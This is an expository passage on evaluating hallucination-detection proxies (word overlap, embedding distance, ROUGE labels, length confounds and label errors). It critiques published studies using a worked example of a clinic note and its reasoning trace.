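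Numbers carried from step to step in a trace need their own check. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes one that allows a quantity to change in the next step, as when "remaining = 50" becomes "remaining = 50 − 12 = 38". It flags later changes only if they exceed 50%, so if a trace gave April's patient count as 150 and several steps later as 120, the 20% drop would not be flagged.

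A synonym list that links "left" with "remaining", as in "there are two left", will pass "two nurses remained" when the source says "two nurses left". Careful lists can avoid this, but they will still tend to pass stronger wording, such as "resigned" for "left", because near-synonyms often differ in what they imply.

**Background facts.** If the words of a permitted fact are added to the source, a number in that fact, such as "30", can match any other claim that contains it. This is why the check missed the claim about 30 departing nurses. Matching the whole fact instead prevents this. The list of permitted facts also has to stay current, as the 37 claims from other guideline versions show.

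**Inferences.** Exempting inferences is safe only if they are checked separately. Otherwise, an unsupported claim such as the flu outbreak goes unflagged when it is mistaken for an inference. Claims are easier to sort by type when each comes with its evidence. *GenProve* (2026) therefore labels each answer sentence as quotation, compression or inference and links it to source sentences, which provide the premises for the separate check.

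*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) gives inferences less weight instead of exempting them. Leaving contradictions aside, the score is the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose reports have a weight of 1 and inferences 0.5, and a trace contains the clinic's steps 1, 2 and 4, with the last two marked as inferences. The score is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75, compared with 0.67 under equal weights. The trace scores higher because the invented outbreak counts for less. In a test on 50 claims, Kamelhar found no clear difference between typed and equal weights.

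**Advice and missing information.** *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, uses a language model to remove opinions and recommendations before scoring. The filter should keep any fact in the advice, such as that there is a flu outbreak.

*MTRAG* (2025) identifies admissions of ignorance with a separate detector that is more than 97% accurate. It gives "I don't know" full marks if the source can't answer the question and zero if it can. This scoring catches the false statement about April, but it requires labels showing which questions the source can answer. Without them, someone has to search the source for the supposedly missing information.

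A cruder fix is to flag only contradictions, which spares every harmless statement in the table but would also let the flu outbreak pass. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, on a score of this kind, answers written from retrieved passages scored about 0.90, while answers written without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict.

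Combining repairs doesn't guarantee much improvement. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, adds approximate matching and arithmetic checks to an exact matcher. It compares the two versions on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked unsupported passages. The paper's figures imply that the share of clean responses wrongly flagged fell from about 68% to 64%, while recall fell from 86.5% to 84.2%. The repaired version's score had an AUROC of 0.67 on text written from structured records but only about 0.57 on summaries and answers from free text, which are closer to most reasoning traces.

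## Unsupported claims that pass

Plain overlap precision passes many unsupported statements even before anyone adds a repair. The five statements below all conflict with the clinic note or add to it, yet they score above 0.7, the cut-off that wrongly flagged seven harmless statements.

| Error | Statement | Overlap precision |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped date | The clinic treated 120 patients in April. | 1.0 |
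| Swapped subject | Two patients left in April. | 1.0 |
| Changed number | The clinic treated 130 patients in March. | 0.8 |
| Negation | No nurses left in April. | 1.0 |
| Invented detail | Two nurses left the clinic in April because of flu. | 0.83 |

If a claim has *n* content words and one of them is wrong, overlap precision falls by 1/*n*. It doesn't fall at all if the wrong word occurs elsewhere in the source, and a long report contains many names and numbers that a model could mix up. The negation doesn't lower the score if the stop list includes "no", and keeping the word would lower it only to 0.75. Splitting statements into claims would reveal only the unsupported claim about the flu, because the other four statements are already single claims.

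Like ROUGE-L, matching three-word sequences instead of single words penalises the correct sentence rather than the unsupported one, and does so more heavily. Four of the five sequences in the swapped-date statement occur in the note, compared with one of five in the correct version with 150 patients.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, measured this kind of overlap on PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about US company filings. In 15,443 pairs of answers, the median share of an answer's three-word sequences that also appeared in the source was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. The ranges overlapped a lot, so flagging answers below 0.453 catches three-quarters of the hallucinated ones but also between a quarter and a half of the faithful ones.

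They then had a language model write false answers of nine kinds and found that the gap nearly closed, with means of 0.321 for faithful answers and 0.271 for hallucinated ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the edits. When the edit swapped a name or number, about 60% of the distinct words in the correct and false answers combined did appear in both, compared with 30% to 42% for the kinds with long insertions. But the gap narrowed because the faithful answers overlapped less with the source than before; the hallucinated answers didn't overlap more. The faithful answers were also unusual, because the model had been told to write something false and had failed. For these reasons, and because the comparison sets means against medians, the result gives little evidence of how much small edits weaken the score in ordinary use.

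### Why embeddings miss the same errors

Many sentence encoders average the vectors of a text's tokens, which dilutes a small edit. As a simplification, suppose that a sentence has *m* tokens whose vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Replacing one token with a new one, also at right angles to the rest, gives a cosine between the old and new sentences of

(*m* − 1)/*m*,

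which is 0.9 for ten tokens and 0.98 for fifty. Real vectors for "March" and "April" are not at right angles, since the two words occur in similar sentences, so the true cosine should be higher still. Training can make an encoder more sensitive to negation, as it did for ROSCOE, though not reliably.

Invented detail can also pass because it often sounds like the subject. Marín gives examples from false answers that a non-expert wrote from memory. One invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals from a Roth IRA, a US retirement account, but all its terms belong to the language of tax and pensions. Another says that the database command GROUP BY splits a query across machines, when it actually combines rows, but the explanation has the same structure as a correct one. A third, however, describes the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding, which introduces terms such as "chaperones"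 that a correct answer wouldn't contain.

Only the third kind of error moves the embedding far. In subjects where answers follow a fixed template, the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 56.9% of pairs, barely better than guessing. In subjects that require explaining how something works, the figure was 87.8%. One person wrote all the false answers, so the size of the difference may partly reflect that person's habits.

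Marín builds a taxonomy on this idea:

- **Type I** answers stay closer to the question than to the source.
- **Type II** answers leave the region of embedding space where suitable answers to the question lie, for example by naming an institution that doesn't exist.
- **Type III** answers are false but stay inside that region, because they share vocabulary, names and sentence structure with a correct answer.

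Step 3 of the clinic trace would be Type III. Marín predicts that the angles between embeddings can reveal the first two types but not Type III. The prediction is reasonable, but the definitions nearly guarantee it because they sort errors by whether the embedding looks normal. A fair test would have people sort the errors without using embeddings.

Marín's own tests don't do this. To find Type II answers, he takes questions with verified answers, computes the direction from each question's vector to its answer's vector, and averages the directions. A new answer is suspect if its direction differs from the average. On 900 claims that experts had labelled, this score had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.45 for an entailment model. On biographies written by GPT-3, the entailment model scored 0.13 higher. Marín attributes this to the biographies mixing Types II and III, but nobody had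 labelled the errors by type, so his explanation remains a guess made after the result.

For Type III, Marín used TruthfulQA, which pairs a true answer with a common misconception for each of 817 questions. Cosine similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.365. He counts this as support for his prediction, but an uninformative score would get 0.5, and reversing this one would give 0.635. The false answers were closer to the questions, probably because they were short and direct while the true ones were longer and hedged. The result shows that cosine similarity responds to style, but not how it would perform if the true and false answers were written in the same style.

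### Thresholds that catch 95% of hallucinations

*The Semantic Illusion*, by Debu Sinha, is the most direct test of how many false alarms it takes to avoid misses. Sinha gave each answer three scores, all of which rise with suspicion:

1. The embedding score is 1 minus the highest cosine between the whole answer and any source document.
2. The entailment score takes each sentence of the answer, finds the document most likely to imply it according to an entailment model, and uses 1 minus the probability for the worst sentence.
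3. The token score is the share of the answer's content tokens whose best similarity to any source token is below 0.3.

He averaged the three with equal weights and used conformal calibration to set a threshold for each dataset that should catch 95% of hallucinated answers.

| Dataset | Origin of the false answers | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in an answer to another question on the same topic | 95.8% | 0% |
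| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models answering questions, summarising or describing data | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 writing biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

On the swapped answers, the two groups' scores didn't overlap. On HaluEval, the threshold flagged every correct answer. A looser threshold that caught 80.6% of the hallucinated answers still flagged 90.2% of the correct ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Each score used alone had a false-alarm rate of 98% to 100%. The rate was 100% for a larger embedding model from OpenAI and 99% for a cross-encoder, which reads the answer and the source together. A combination of two entailment models did better, at 57%.

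GPT-4o-mini, prompted to label each answer "faithful" or "hallucination", raised false alarms on 7% of correct answers. It caught only 67% of the hallucinated ones, so the 7% isn't comparable with the 100% above. Sinha estimated that the combined score would have a false-alarm rate of about 78% if it also caught 67%, so GPT-4o-mini still did much better on this dataset. Its exact false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the appendix gives 11% for what seems to be the same test.

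Sinha concludes that real hallucinations keep the meaning and style of faithful text while changing the facts, and that no similarity measure can detect the change. He calls this the semantic illusion.

### Checking the study

In Sinha's results, hallucinated texts scored higher than faithful ones on both WikiBio and HaluEval, as the design intended. The gap is wider on WikiBio, where the means are 0.162 for hallucinated and 0.066 for faithful texts, than on HaluEval, where they are 0.332 and 0.302. Sinha misreads these numbers when he writes that the direction of the score is reversed on WikiBio, and part of his argument treats this supposed reversal as a sign that GPT-3 makes a different kind of error from ChatGPT.

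The WikiBio false-alarm rate is also very imprecise, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contain hallucinations and only about 19 are faithful. A 50% rate measured on 19 biographies has a 95% interval from roughly 29% to 71%. Sinha reports an accuracy of 91.6%, but flagging every biography would have been about 92% accurate.

The label "real" is a bigger problem for *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), because ChatGPT wrote most of its errors on request. The researchers gave ChatGPT a passage, a question and the right answer, and told it to write a false answer that sounded plausible. In one example, it changed "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". They had ChatGPT write two false answers to each question by different methods, then used a second prompt to have it choose the more convincing one. This produced 30,000 false texts for question answering, dialogue and summarisation.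 The benchmark's only naturally occurring errors are in a separate set of 5,000 replies to general user requests, where people found hallucinations in 977.

Sinha used answers that came in correct and false pairs, so they must be from the manufactured part. His contrast between synthetic errors, with 0% false alarms, and real errors, with 100%, is therefore between two kinds of deliberate error, careless swaps and answers designed to deceive. This matches the examples from the clinic note, but it can't show how often models make such convincing errors when they are meant to answer correctly.

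RAGTruth is better evidence on that point, since its errors arose in ordinary tasks and people marked them. The false-alarm rate on RAGTruth comes from 65 faithful responses and has a 95% interval from 77% to 94.5%. Flagging 94.5% of responses at random would give a false-alarm rate of 94.5%, so the combined score was at best somewhat better than chance. But the embedding score used one vector for each whole response, and a long, accurate summary with one bad phrase should have a vector close to that of the source. Scoring each claim separately might work better, but Sinha didn't try it.

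Sinha also scored answers without their questions, which matters for HaluEval because many of its correct answers are fragments. For example, the correct answer to a question about a politician's party is "Conservative", which on its own makes no claim that a passage could imply. Some of the false alarms may come from this and would disappear if a program first rewrote each answer as a full sentence. The missing questions can't explain all the false alarms, though, because the GPT-4o-mini judge didn't see the questions either.

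### The opposite result on the same benchmark

Marín's taxonomy paper seems to contradict all this, though the two studies differ in several ways. On HaluEval's question-answering set, plain cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.805 for his Semantic Grounding Index and 0.748 for a small entailment model.

| | Sinha | Marín |
|---|---|---|
| Text compared with the answer | Source documents | Question |
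| Encoder for cosine | BGE-base | Sentence-T5-large |
| HaluEval sample | 629 hallucinated answers for calibration, task not named | 10,000 from question answering |
| Reported result | False alarms at a threshold | AUROC |

A false-alarm rate of 100% at one threshold is compatible with an AUROC of 0.941. If 5.5% of hallucinated answers have the lowest scores of all and the rest have the highest, a threshold can catch 94.5% of hallucinated answers and also flag every correct answer, yet the AUROC is 0.945. Sinha reports only one threshold for the embedding score alone, so its ranking could be anywhere from useless to excellent. He reports more thresholds for the combined score, and they imply an AUROC of at most about 0.71. The choice of measure therefore can't explain the difference between the combined score and Marín's cosine.

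**Comparison text.** Marín's cosine doesn't use the source at all. It measures how close the answer is to the question, and his entailment model also compares the answer with the question. An earlier paper of his, *Semantic Grounding Index*, reports distance from the question and distance from the source separately for 5,000 HaluEval answers. It expresses each gap between correct and false answers in standard deviations, *d*. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, then

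AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2) and false-alarm rate at 95% recall = Φ(1.645 − *d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For distance from the source, with the same BGE-base encoder that Sinha used, *d* was 0.41. This gives an AUROC of 0.61 and a false-alarm rate of 89%. The paper doesn't make clear which group was farther from the source. If it was the correct answers, the false-alarm rate would be 98%.

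Sinha's means and spreads for the combined score give a *d* of about 0.23, or an AUROC of 0.56. So both authors' results show that distance from the source hardly separates HaluEval's answers. For distance from the question, *d* was between 1.39 and 1.62, depending on the encoder. Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing the answer with different texts.

The encoder and sample probably matter less. Five encoders gave similar results in Marín's earlier paper, and Sinha's scores stayed poor with a different encoder. But Sinha doesn't say which HaluEval task he used, and results could differ between summaries and short answers.

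Answer length may affect both distances, because HaluEval's false answers average 66 characters and its correct ones 14, according to *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023). *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same tendency.

One contradiction remains between Marín's own papers. In the earlier one, false answers were closer to the question than correct ones, with a *d* of 1.50 for the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. In the taxonomy, correct answers were closer in 88% to 97% of pairs, including 97.2% with the same encoder. The earlier result is easier to believe, since a longer answer has more room to repeat the question's words. It also fits the idea behind the Index that a model ignoring its source stays close to the question. Mixed-up labels or a difference in how Marín prepared the answers could produce such a reversal, but the papers don't contain enough detail to determine the cause.

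The taxonomy's figures for the Index match those in the earlier paper to three decimal places, although the stated sample is twice as large. Three rows have the same encoder names as before, but the row now labelled Sentence-T5-large is identical to the old MiniLM row, and the new MiniLM row is identical to the old average over five encoders. The 0.805 is therefore probably not a new measurement.

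Until someone repeats the comparison, the 0.941 figure is not good evidence that embeddings can catch HaluEval's errors. Even if the figure is right, it is based on similarity to the question, which can't show whether a source supports a claim.

### Similarity to a true biography

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) shows, in a much larger sample, how close an invented claim can be to the truth. It introduces NameRank, a measure of how widely language models recognise a person, software tool or other named thing. Li and Shi asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 names, adding a short description such as the person's job and field. An LLM judge compared each response with a reference text of verified facts. A response counted as recognition if it included at least one specific, true fact that nobody could guess from the description.

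Li and Shi also measured the cosine between each response and the reference text. Excluding refusals, the mean was 0.88 for 84,518 responses that showed recognition and 0.80 for 43,831 that didn't. They report that the two groups overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. Their explanation is that an invented biography of a computer scientist still describes work in roughly the right field. The clearest failures were confident, wholly invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

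The sample is large enough to make the difference in means reliable, but the paper reports no AUROC or measure of spread. If both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of 0.08 would mean an AUROC of 0.87. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it would be 0.71. Cosine could therefore still help rank responses, even though it can't replace the judge.

The labels also don't show whether a response's claims are supported. A response counted as showing recognition if it contained one true fact, even if it also contained invented claims. The other group included vague responses that only restated the description and may contain nothing false. Li and Shi also had a reference text for every name, but a proxy for unsupported claims has to work without one.

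### Whether better models make the proxies weaker

Sinha argues that embedding proxies lose their value as models improve, because better models make more plausible mistakes. A weak model might invent an unrelated flu outbreak, while a stronger one might put the right number in the wrong month. These proxies would detect only the first error.

His evidence is partly that the false-alarm rate was lower on GPT-3's biographies than on ChatGPT's HaluEval answers. He also read 30 examples from each dataset and found that 73% of the GPT-3 errors were invented biographical facts, while 87% of the ChatGPT errors were subtle rewordings or faulty inferences. But GPT-3's biographies were meant to be accurate, whereas ChatGPT was instructed to write convincing falsehoods. The tasks and text lengths also differ, and any of these differences could explain the contrast without a change in model quality.

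RAGTruth allows a fairer comparison because several models did the same kinds of task. The false-alarm rates were 86% for Llama 2, 88% for Mistral and 89% for OpenAI's models. These data neither support nor refute the claim. The differences are too small to be meaningful with only 65 faithful responses across all the models, and the rates are already so high that a stronger model's rate could not be much higher.

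Marín's pairs offer some indirect support. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model than the 2023 ChatGPT, write plausible false answers to his 212 questions. The cosine similarity between these and the correct answers averaged 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for the non-expert's false answers. But the model's answers were no harder to detect by their distance from the question. The correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 73% to 76% of the model's pairs and 69% to 78% of the non-expert's. The evidence is also limited because the model wrote false answers deliberately and no older model answered the same questions.

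Friel and Sanyal make a related point about older benchmarks. On SummEval, a set of summaries by 24 early models, a score based on how improbable the text is under a language model agreed fairly well with human ratings of consistency, with a correlation of 0.46. They attribute this to a few very weak models that produced nearly incoherent text. On harder tasks with newer models, a similar score was close to guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.52. This shows that bad writing can make a detector seem effective, but the score measures probability, not overlap with a source or distance from it.

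To test the claim properly, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same sources and tasks, have people label the naturally occurring errors, and calculate the proxy's AUROC for each model. None of these studies did this, so the claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

Better models reduce a proxy's precision by lowering the prevalence of unsupported claims. Friel and Sanyal had GPT-4 check the older SummEval summaries and ChatGPT's summaries of the same documents. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of the older summaries and 3% of ChatGPT's. A proxy with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 on both sets would have a precision of 57% on the older summaries and 14% on ChatGPT's.

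## When good agreement misleads

A proxy can make all the errors described so far and still do well in a validation test if the test labels contain the same errors. This easily happens when researchers save money by taking labels from a second automatic rule instead of from people.

Suppose someone labels the steps of the clinic trace using ROUGE-L precision, ignoring stop words, and calls a step unsupported if it scores below 0.7. Steps 1 and 3 score 1, step 2 scores 0.6 and step 4 scores 0, so steps 2 and 4 are labeled unsupported. Overlap precision also gives those two steps its lowest scores, so its AUROC is 1 against these labels, but 0.625 against a careful reader's labels. Both methods match the same words, so both score the correct 25% lower than the wrong month.

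### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how label errors affect a measured AUROC. They studied scores that predict whether an answer is correct, but the argument applies to any score with yes-or-no labels. Write *A* for the AUROC against the truth, *a* for the share of "supported" labels that are right and *b* for the share of "unsupported" labels that are right. If the label errors are unrelated to the score, their result simplifies to

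measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*A* − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1).

If two proxies have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70, and the labels have *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.75, the measured AUROCs are 0.71 and 0.64. Both are too low, but the better proxy still scores higher, and with enough data it will do so whenever *a* + *b* is greater than 1.

The formula fails when label errors depend on something the score also measures, as when annotators skim and pass step 3. This distortion differs in size between proxies, so the worse proxy may rank first. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the distortion.

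### Detectors tested on ROUGE labels

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Denis Janiak and colleagues measured how much a hallucination detector's test results depend on the labels. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without seeing a source passage. The researchers labeled each answer in two ways, both using the dataset's short reference answer. Under the first, common in earlier studies, an answer counted as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference was below 0.3. For the second, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer agreed with the reference. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

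The detectors used neither a source nor a reference answer. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question ten times, and Eigenscore does something similar with the model's internal activations. eRank measures how many dimensions those activations spread over. The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers, with answer length as a baseline.

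| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

Janiak and colleagues report that established detectors lost up to 45.9% of their performance. The largest loss was for perplexity on Mistral's answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The 45.9% is this fall as a share of the lower figure, and as a share of the original it is 31.5%. Both percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%.

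Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better on the judge's labels than on the ROUGE labels for Llama's answers, although the paper's conclusion refers to steep drops across all methods. The two kinds of label also differed less for Llama. On NQ-Open, ROUGE accepted 24.2% of Llama's answers and the judge accepted 43.2%, compared with 7.8% and 39.0% for Mistral. Adding five short example answers to the prompt narrowed Mistral's gap to 20.9% and 35.8%, and perplexity's score then fell by 0.172 between ROUGE and judge labels instead of 0.268.

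### The 200 human-labelled answers

A gap between two automatic labels doesn't show which of them is wrong. Three people therefore each labelled Mistral's answers to 200 NQ-Open questions, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.799. The table compares the automatic labels with the human consensus on which answers were wrong.

| Automatic label | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
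| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

These figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers. Each method caught 67 of them, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24.

Janiak and colleagues built the sample around cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these rates don't apply to answers in general. One of the two must be wrong in every such case, which makes errors more common than in a random sample. The sample must also have included some cases where the two agreed, although an appendix implies that it didn't. If it had contained only disagreements, exactly one method would have flagged each wrong answer, and the two recalls would add up to 1, which they don't.

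ROUGE does better when evaluated on all of Mistral's answers. Measured against the judge's labels, its precision was 0.629 and its recall was 0.971, averaged over the three datasets. Those labels contain errors, but the comparison suggests that ROUGE also raises many false alarms in ordinary use, though fewer than the 200 answers imply.

One paragraph of *The Illusion of Progress* states that ROUGE has high precision but misses many errors, while the table shows the opposite. The preprint contained this mistake twice, and the published version corrects only one instance.

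### The length confound

ROUGE's most frequent mistake was to reject correct answers because they were long. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a 12-word sentence that gave the right year, 1813. The reference answer was just "1813", so only one word matched, giving an F1 of 2 × 1 / (12 + 1) = 0.15. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3, even if it is correct. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes when the reference is "24 episodes".

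Any detector that responds to length will therefore seem to find hallucinations. Length alone did better than every detector in the study on the ROUGE labels for NQ-Open, for both models. Some detectors also depend heavily on length, such as Eigenscore, whose correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Length may not explain every loss, though. Perplexity lost the most on Mistral's answers, but its correlation with their length was weaker, at −0.42.

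Janiak and colleagues then tested what happens when answers get longer but contain no new information. They repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers and measured a detector's AUROC against ROUGE labels.

| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

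The paper doesn't name the detector, though two of the three starting values match those for perplexity. The values probably rise because repeating a correct answer can get it labeled a hallucination. "It appeared in 1813" has four words and an F1 of 0.4 against "1813", but repeating it once makes it eight words and lowers the F1 to 0.22. After four repetitions, only a one-word answer can still pass against a one-word reference, so the labels depend almost entirely on length.

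Length still predicted the judge's labels better than guessing, and wrong answers tended to be longer. When a prompt asked for detailed answers instead of brief ones, accuracy fell from 70% to 60%. The paper concludes in its main text that length contributes to errors, but argues in an appendix that it is not a direct cause. The data can't show whether length itself causes errors, because a longer answer has more room for mistakes, but a model may also write more when it doesn't know the answer.

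Santilli and colleagues found the same confound in tests with four models and eight detection scores. Length-only baselines were competitive when the labels came from ROUGE or BERTScore, so embedding-based labels can have this problem too. The baselines ranked last when the labels came from LLM judges. Those judges also agreed best with people on 450 answers that each had four human labels.

In the study by Janiak and colleagues, length did not always score lowest against the judge's labels. When the prompt included example answers, length averaged 0.693 on Mistral's answers, almost the same as Eigenscore's 0.694, but on Llama's answers it averaged 0.671, compared with about 0.747 for Eigenscore. The real predictive value of length seems to vary between models, so each validation has to measure it again.

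### A score and a label from the same 50 characters

Besides a sensitivity to length, a score and its label can share the stretch of text they are computed from. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examines such cases.

Two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, responded to 450 prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive refusals. A score measured how much the wording differed between the first 50 characters of the two responses, and was meant to find prompts that only one model refused. A simple label recorded whether only one response had a refusal phrase in those 50 characters. The score had an AUROC of 0.985 against this label, but 0.592 against the verdict of an LLM judge that read both complete responses.

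The models' habitual openings probably explain most of the gap. When asked about the best way to steal a car, Gemma began with "I cannot provide", while Qwen began by announcing a thinking process and refused later. The openings look very different and only one contains a refusal phrase, so both the score and the keyword rule's label wrongly indicated a disagreement. The judge found no disagreement in 11 of the 13 pairs that the rule flagged.

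The 0.592 is uncertain because the judge made mistakes. In a blind check of 109 prompts, the judge found disagreements on 15.6%, while human annotators found them on only 2.8% (three prompts). Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.266. Weon and Kang therefore use the refusal case as motivation and rely on a more controlled test for their main result.

That test used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The proxy label recorded whether a response contained the text of the correct answer, and the target label recorded whether the response was judged correct. The researchers kept the scoring method, the search rule and the correctness labels fixed, and varied only how much of each response they scored and searched.

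The 50-character version of the score had an AUROC of 0.697 against the proxy label but 0.513 against correctness, a gap of 0.184. At 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. Someone choosing by the proxy label alone would have picked the 50-character version, which agreed with that label most but predicted correctness about as well as chance.

Searching the complete response instead shrinks the gap at 50 characters to 0.016, but only because the score then predicts neither label, with AUROCs of 0.529 and 0.513. Weon and Kang prefer to search only the text after the first 50 characters. The AUROC against that label was 0.634, so the openings helped to predict whether the answer's text would appear later, but not whether the response was correct. Taking the label from unseen text removes the direct overlap, but the label can still measure something other than correctness.

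To look for the cause, they also deleted the models' recurring openings from responses to 1,319 prompts in another refusal test, OR-Bench, and scored the responses again. The AUROC against the keyword label fell from 0.866 to 0.596, while deleting the same amount of text at random lowered it by only 0.042. The AUROC against the judge stayed near chance, at 0.517 before the openings were deleted and 0.521 after.

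Embeddings did not solve the problem. When Weon and Kang replaced the word-based score on XSTest with two sentence encoders, the AUROCs were 0.943 and 0.962 against the keyword label but only 0.610 and 0.602 against the judge.

These results don't show that the failure is common. The audit covered 20 combinations of task and text length, and only one met the criterion for a score failing to rank its target. One more warranted caution, five raised no concern, and the other 13 had too little evidence to judge. The researchers also added five of their decision rules after seeing results. But such failures could easily go unnoticed, because only three of the 38 papers they surveyed on routing queries between models included a check of the labels against the property the labels were meant to represent.

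### What carries over to support

Neither study tested whether a source supports a claim. Janiak and colleagues compared answers with reference answers, and Weon and Kang studied refusals and correctness. The sizes of their gaps therefore can't be applied to overlap precision or embedding distance. Overlap precision, for example, lacks ROUGE F1's automatic penalty for length. The general argument still applies, because it requires only that the errors in a score and its label are related. For support proxies, such errors could come from copied wording, stock phrases or the way a benchmark was built.

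*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) illustrates the benchmark problem. It tested 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On those four, a simple comparison of wording had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.98 (highest on HaluEval). On the other two, which contain freely generated responses, it did about as well as guessing. The published formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it isn't clear how the comparison scored a single answer.

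Benchmarks of freely generated text can contain spurious correlations too. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the leading detectors' success on RAGTruth to such a correlation. All the detectors they analysed performed close to random on data unlike their training data.

### Checks for a support proxy

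The first check is to compare the proxy with length alone. The four clinic steps have 7, 8, 7 and 6 words. Ranking shorter steps as more likely to be unsupported gives an AUROC of 0.875 against the careful reader's labels, compared with 0.625 for overlap precision. With only four steps, this result is an accident, but a proxy that can't beat a word count on several hundred claims has not been shown to detect anything more useful than length.

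The choice between "longer is worse" and "shorter is worse" should use the same separate labels as the threshold. Calculating the proxy's AUROC only from pairs of claims with similar lengths also helps, because length then contributes little. Another quick test is to repeat a claim's text. This changes the length but not the support, so neither the score nor an automatic label should change much.

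If a score reads only part of the text, an automatic label should come from the rest. For example, a proxy that uses the opening of a trace to predict unsupported claims should be tested against labels for later claims. This separation is impossible when a proxy compares a complete claim with its source, because any label of support depends on the same two texts. Weon and Kang point out that sharing text is not a fault in itself. When the score and label share text, the label should use a different kind of evidence. For instance, recalculating the clinic's 25% from the monthly figures tests a word-overlap score better than a second word count does.

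Their deletion test also works for support proxies. Someone could remove stock phrases such as "according to the note" from every claim and recalculate the scores, leaving the labels unchanged. If agreement with the automatic label drops sharply while agreement with human labels barely changes, the phrases were producing much of the proxy's apparent success.

A validation should report a proxy's agreement with blind annotators as well as with any automatic label, using the same random or weighted sample of claims for both. For the clinic trace, it should report both the 1 against ROUGE-L and the 0.625 against the reader. Labels from an LLM judge need the same comparison. Santilli and colleagues warn that if one language model helps produce both the score and the label, its errors may inflate the result.

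## When to use an entailment model or an LLM judge instead

Step 3 of the clinic trace gets a perfect overlap score because all its words come from the note. An entailment model or an LLM judge processes the claim and the source together, so it can detect that 120 belongs to March and 150 to April. Both use more compute than a proxy and also make mistakes.

### How the two checkers work

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis. In a support check, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The model learns from labelled pairs, and some training sets target the errors that proxies miss. Valjakka and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 trained on six datasets. One of them, PAWS, contains pairs that share most of their words but in a different order.

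The model learned what counts as support from these examples, so a user can't instruct it to accept common knowledge or to recalculate the 25% in step 2. It is also better at checking facts than inferences, as Jacovi and colleagues found with a T5 model on REVEAL.

An LLM judge receives the claim, the source and a written criterion, and generates a verdict. The criterion can permit rounding or common knowledge, and the judge can work through the arithmetic before generating the verdict. But the verdicts depend on the wording of the criterion and on the choice of judge. In Mohammadi's pilot, the choice of judge was enough to change the ranking of two models.

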